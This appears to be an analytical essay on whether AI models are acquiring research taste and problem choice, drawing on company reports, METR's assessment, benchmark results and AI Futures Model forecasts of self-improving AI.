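AI companies say that people still choose the problems. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that people supply the goal for engineering work but no longer need to supply the method, and that Claude remains well behind people at choosing goals. In its account of the experiment on supervision, people's only meaningful role was to set the direction.

Anthropic also tested smaller choices. In its researchers' working sessions with Claude from January to March 2026, it found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%. If the two percentages came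 from separate samples, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 30, so the improvement is probably real.

Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. A model could do better than the researcher at most of those moments and worse at most others. The test's advantage over tests on published methods is that the right answers came from private sessions that no paper describes. But each choice was about the next step in an investigation that a person had already started.

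In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced regular figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing. According to 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, Claude led about 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

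Here, Claude "leads" research when a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while Claude does most of the work. Claude could therefore lead all of Anthropic's research while people chose every problem. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates the figures to Claude leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. On this definition, that would be a forecast about who carries out research, and we could infer little from it about who decides what the research is for. Todd also forecasts that the work could be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. That implies something about direction-setting, but it extends the curve to a kind of work that has contributed nothing to it so far.

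OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which people set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

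OpenAI also sorted the text its agents write by type of research work. High-level planning, which includes deciding what to work on and what to continue, still accounts for a minimal fraction of the text. This is a weak measure of influence, because one page of planning can determine what agents do in 10,000 pages of code. How often people help the agents is more informative. Over the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of those interventions were presumably small corrections, but agents that need steering within a day's task are unlikely to be ready to plan a year's work.

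Companies might get such statements wrong or shade them, so an outside check is valuable. The most thorough so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

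METR found that this help does not yet amount to independent research. Globaia, a website that summarises the assessment, reports that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI does not yet make major advances on its own in the most important parts of model training, although researchers describe "signs of life". Much of METR's evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that it is unclear how far it applies to messier work. Choosing a research problem is among the research tasks least likely to have a clear answer.

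Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions, including that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out, so outsiders can't check whether METR considered problem choice as a possible bottleneck.

The companies' statements all describe who makes the decision, but not how much a model shapes it beforehand. If a researcher asks a model for possible projects, gets 20, and picks one, the researcher has set the direction, but every option came from the model. In Sourbut's terms, the researcher is the critic and the model is the chef. If models tend to propose similar things, as they did in IdeaTaste, a company could hand over much of its direction-setting to them even while a person approves every project.

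### If taste is mostly memory

On the memory view, taste comes from knowing how past ideas turned out, so a researcher who knows 500 outcomes has better taste than one who knows 50. A model can absorb more outcomes than anyone could read about in a lifetime.

The view also implies that taste needs constant upkeep. Sourbut describes three ways to improve taste: making more observations, learning more from each one, and deliberating longer. Models' strengths differ across the three.

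Reading gives models far more observations than people get, but rereading the same literature adds little. After that, a model needs new outcomes, and someone has to pay for the experiments that produce them. In TasteVal, a run directed by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and contained about 24 experiments, or roughly $12 per experiment. At that price, collecting 6,000 outcomes, as many as the pairs of ideas that Wen and colleagues used for training, would cost about $70,000, a trivial amount for an AI company. But an experiment that uses 1,000 chips for a day costs $60,000 at TasteVal's price of $2.50 per chip-hour, so 6,000 of them would cost $360 million.

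Experiments that use little compute can supply a long record of what worked, but mostly for small systems, and some of their lessons are wrong at full scale, as happened in Anthropic's experiment on supervision. A model that learned from thousands of these experiments might become very good at judging small experiments without becoming as good at judging full-scale ones.

Models seem weaker at learning from each observation. In TasteVal, Claude Fable 5.1 bundled several runs into one experiment, while the best experts usually changed one thing at a time. A researcher who changes three things at once and sees an improvement can't tell which change caused it. With better experimental habits, a model would learn more for the same money.

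Deliberation time is the easiest thing to increase. Jaffe and Sherburn kept Claude Opus 5.0 thinking while its experiments ran and found an apparent gain, which they equate with 1.4 months of progress along the recent trend, though it may be due to chance. But thinking draws on what the researcher already knows, and in Wang and colleagues' test, records from the same set-up helped far more than extra reasoning.

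Without fresh outcomes, a model's advantage would fade as the field moved on. Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the best human experts, an advantage of 1.3 over parity. Suppose its developers stop training it and the advantage halves every 12 months. The multiplier would then be

1 + 1.3 / 2 = 1.65 after one year, and 1 + 1.3 / 4 ≈ 1.33 after two.

The 12 months are an assumption, since nobody has measured how fast a model's taste fades. The example may also understate the decline, because it assumes the model falls only to the experts' level. Experts keep learning, so a model that had stopped learning could fall behind them. Web search would slow the decline. For now, fading hardly matters to the leading companies, whose newest models have been doubling their multiplier every three months, but it would matter a lot if new outcomes became scarce.

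Much of the most recent record of what worked is private. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A log of which training ideas worked could reasonably be expected to do that, whether or not the removed passages contained one. 杨 reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at Anthropic at the same time in August, and OpenAI says that its number of experiments per active researcher reached a new high that month, partly because the company had more computing power. If companies train models on such results, including the failures, their internal models will have taste that nobody can acquire from papers, and tests built from the public literature will not reveal it.

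All these routes work better for experiments than for problems. Thousands of agents can learn overnight whether thousands of settings help, but not whether a problem was worth a year, because that depends on what the rest of the field does with the answer. More computing therefore speeds up verdicts on experiments enormously and verdicts on problems only a little. The main source of verdicts on problems is still the history of science, which models have already read, and old verdicts are the most likely to be out of date. So even if the memory view is right, it gives a reason to expect taste in problems to grow more slowly than taste in experiments.

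### If taste takes more than memory

Good taste might instead depend heavily on something a record doesn't contain. This is most likely a causal model that a researcher uses to judge when to disregard the record, as with the edge detector for a small set of medical scans.

A model could score well on most current tests without ever contradicting the record of what has worked for a good reason. Wen and colleagues trained and tested models on pairs of ideas that mostly concern methods close to ones researchers had already compared, so a model can judge many of them correctly with a good general rule. TasteVal's short runs favour established techniques, IdeaTaste counts an unusual proposal as a mismatch, and TASTE rewards agreement with a few researchers.

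Models already reason about causes to some degree. Extra reasoning makes them better at predicting results, and Opus 5 correctly rejected a change to the Muon optimiser even though similar cases suggested it would work. Nobody knows whether that ability will grow into the judgement needed to choose a problem. Anthropic accepts that more computing and data may be unable to produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case progress would need a new idea on the scale of the transformer. It thinks this is unlikely because every capability it can measure, including the "squishier" ones, has so far followed the same curve, but it has no good measure of problem choice.

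Anthropic's other argument doesn't depend on models acquiring taste. If direction-setting is only a single-digit percentage of research work and Claude does the rest, each person can steer many more projects. At 8%, someone who spent 8 of every 100 working hours choosing directions could spend all 100 on it and oversee 12.5 times as much work. That upper limit assumes that agents need no supervision, that there is enough compute for every project, and that a researcher's twelfth-best idea is as good as the best. People would also still be the bottleneck. OpenAI similarly says that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

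### What a forecast does with taste

Forecasts of AI progress represent taste as a number, so it matters what that number measures. One of the best-known forecasts is the AI Futures Model, published in December 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and three colleagues at the AI Futures Project. Jaffe and Sherburn explain that once AI has automated all coding, the model's forecast becomes highly sensitive to how fast research taste improves. This is probably because chips then limit how much code a group can run, and taste determines how much the group learns from each chip-hour.

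The forecast allows for a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research arrive sooner than the last. As an invented example, suppose software improves in steps, and each step needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before because the easy gains go first. Suppose each step also raises AI's score by 4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. More capable AI has better taste, so it does research faster.

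If taste doubles every 8 points, a step multiplies it by 2^(4/8) ≈ 1.41. Research needs grow by a factor of 1.5 per step, so each step takes 1.5 / 1.41 ≈ 1.06 times as long as the last, and progress gradually slows. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, a step multiplies it by 2^(4/4.6) ≈ 1.83, and each step takes only 0.82 times as long as the last. If the first step takes a year, any number of steps would then fit into about five and a half years. This modest change in the doubling rate turns a gradual slowdown into runaway progress, though in reality something else would run out first.

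Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026 imply that taste doubles about every 8 points. In TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn put their rate into the AI Futures Model and ran 10,000 simulations.

| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Index points for taste to double | about 8 | 4.6 |
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
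| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |

Substituting Jaffe and Sherburn's rate for Kokotajlo's moves the median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from the middle of 2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The 95% interval for their rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, so their data don't rule out the rate Kokotajlo had already assumed. Before December 2025 the multiplier doubled only every 15.7 points. The substitution also assumes that the faster rate will continue for years and that experiments on one chip apply to research that uses many thousands.

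### Does problem choice keep pace?

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problems, but the AI Futures Model needs a rate for taste as a whole, so Jaffe and Sherburn also assumed that the parts of taste they did not measure improve as fast as the part they did. They say that if those parts improve more slowly, their results are upper bounds.

Suppose overall taste combines taste in choosing experiments with taste in choosing problems, each with some share. If each share is 50%, doubling taste in experiments alone multiplies overall taste by √2, or about 1.41. The table shows how many index points overall taste would take to double. The middle column assumes that taste in problems doesn't improve, and the last column assumes that it doubles every 15.7 points, the rate for experiments before December 2025.

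| Share of taste that comes from choosing experiments | Problem choice does not improve | Problem choice improves at the older rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 75% | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 9.2 | 7.1 |
| 25% | 18.4 | 9.8 |

Kokotajlo assumed about 8. If problem choice isn't improving and accounts for more than about 42% of taste, TasteVal's result should make him expect superintelligence later than he did before. Nobody has measured how much of taste problem choice accounts for.

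TasteVal contains some evidence that models are improving just as fast at harder kinds of judgement. On the four problems that Jaffe and Sherburn ran both with and without a visible score, the multiplier rose about eightfold between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.0 with the score and about nine and a half times without it. Without a score, a model has to decide what counts as progress, which is a step towards deciding what to work on. Still, this compares two models on four problems, and the instructions had already described the goal in general terms.

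SnyderBench suggests otherwise, since the newest models beat a leading scholar on design but mostly not on questions. No study gives problem choice a multiplier comparable to TasteVal's, so the assumption that the two improve together is essentially a guess.

Whether people still choose the problems also affects estimates of when AI could speed up progress in algorithms without further human help. Tom Cunningham and colleagues studied this question in a 2026 analysis of the economics of self-improving AI. As Jaffe and Sherburn summarise it, each extra index point must raise the effective amount of research by about 17%, and Cunningham's group used AI's reported effect on researchers' work to estimate a rise of about 9%. They left taste for later. At one doubling every 4.6 points, better taste makes each unit of experimental computing do about 16% more per index point. With that added, progress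 sustains itself for most of the values that Cunningham's group considers plausible for how strongly better researchers speed up research.

This holds only if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. A handful of people who only chose problems would cost much less than a third, so the condition might come close to being met. But by the companies' own accounts, people in their laboratories still do far more than choose problems.

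### Shallow and deep improvements

Cunningham and Manish Shetty, writing for METR in 2026, offer a reason to doubt that recent rates of progress will last. In their "apple-picking" model of AI research, shallow improvements, such as better settings, are easy to reach, while deep ones need a new idea. Jaffe and Sherburn apply this to their own results. They say that progress on TasteVal, as on many other tests of AI research, has come mostly from shallow and moderate improvements, and that it may slow if the next ones are deeper. None of the 540 model submissions they labelled contained an invented part.

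How much AI speeds up research depends on the way deep ideas arrive. Suppose people take a year to find a new idea, which then leads to four years of shallow improvements before the field needs another. If AI does the shallow work ten times as fast and people still find the ideas, the five-year cycle shrinks to 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 years, about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the shallow work took no time, finding the idea would still take a year, so research could go at most five times as fast.

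But deep ideas might instead arrive once every five years, regardless of what the rest of the field does. AI would then finish the follow-up work on each idea in about five months, and the field would wait for the next one. Research measured during those five months would appear ten times faster than before, although the long-run pace hadn't changed. The doubling of pace that METR found fits either possibility, because it covers about a year and mostly well-specified tasks.

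Anthropic thinks many easy improvements remain. It argues that paradigm-shifting ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude already does well. If that is right, AI could speed up research for a long time without ever choosing a research direction. There is also some sign that models can now find harder ideas, since submissions that restructured a published method were rare in TasteVal before GPT-5.6 Sol and have become more common.

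The rarity of deep ideas makes Anthropic confident, but it also limits what a model can learn about them. If only a few arrive in a decade, the record contains very few successes to generalise from, and nobody knows how many failures went unrecorded. A rule drawn from so few cases mostly reflects luck, as it did in the record of 20 ideas. Memory can therefore teach a model a lot about finding easy improvements, but very little about which new direction to start.
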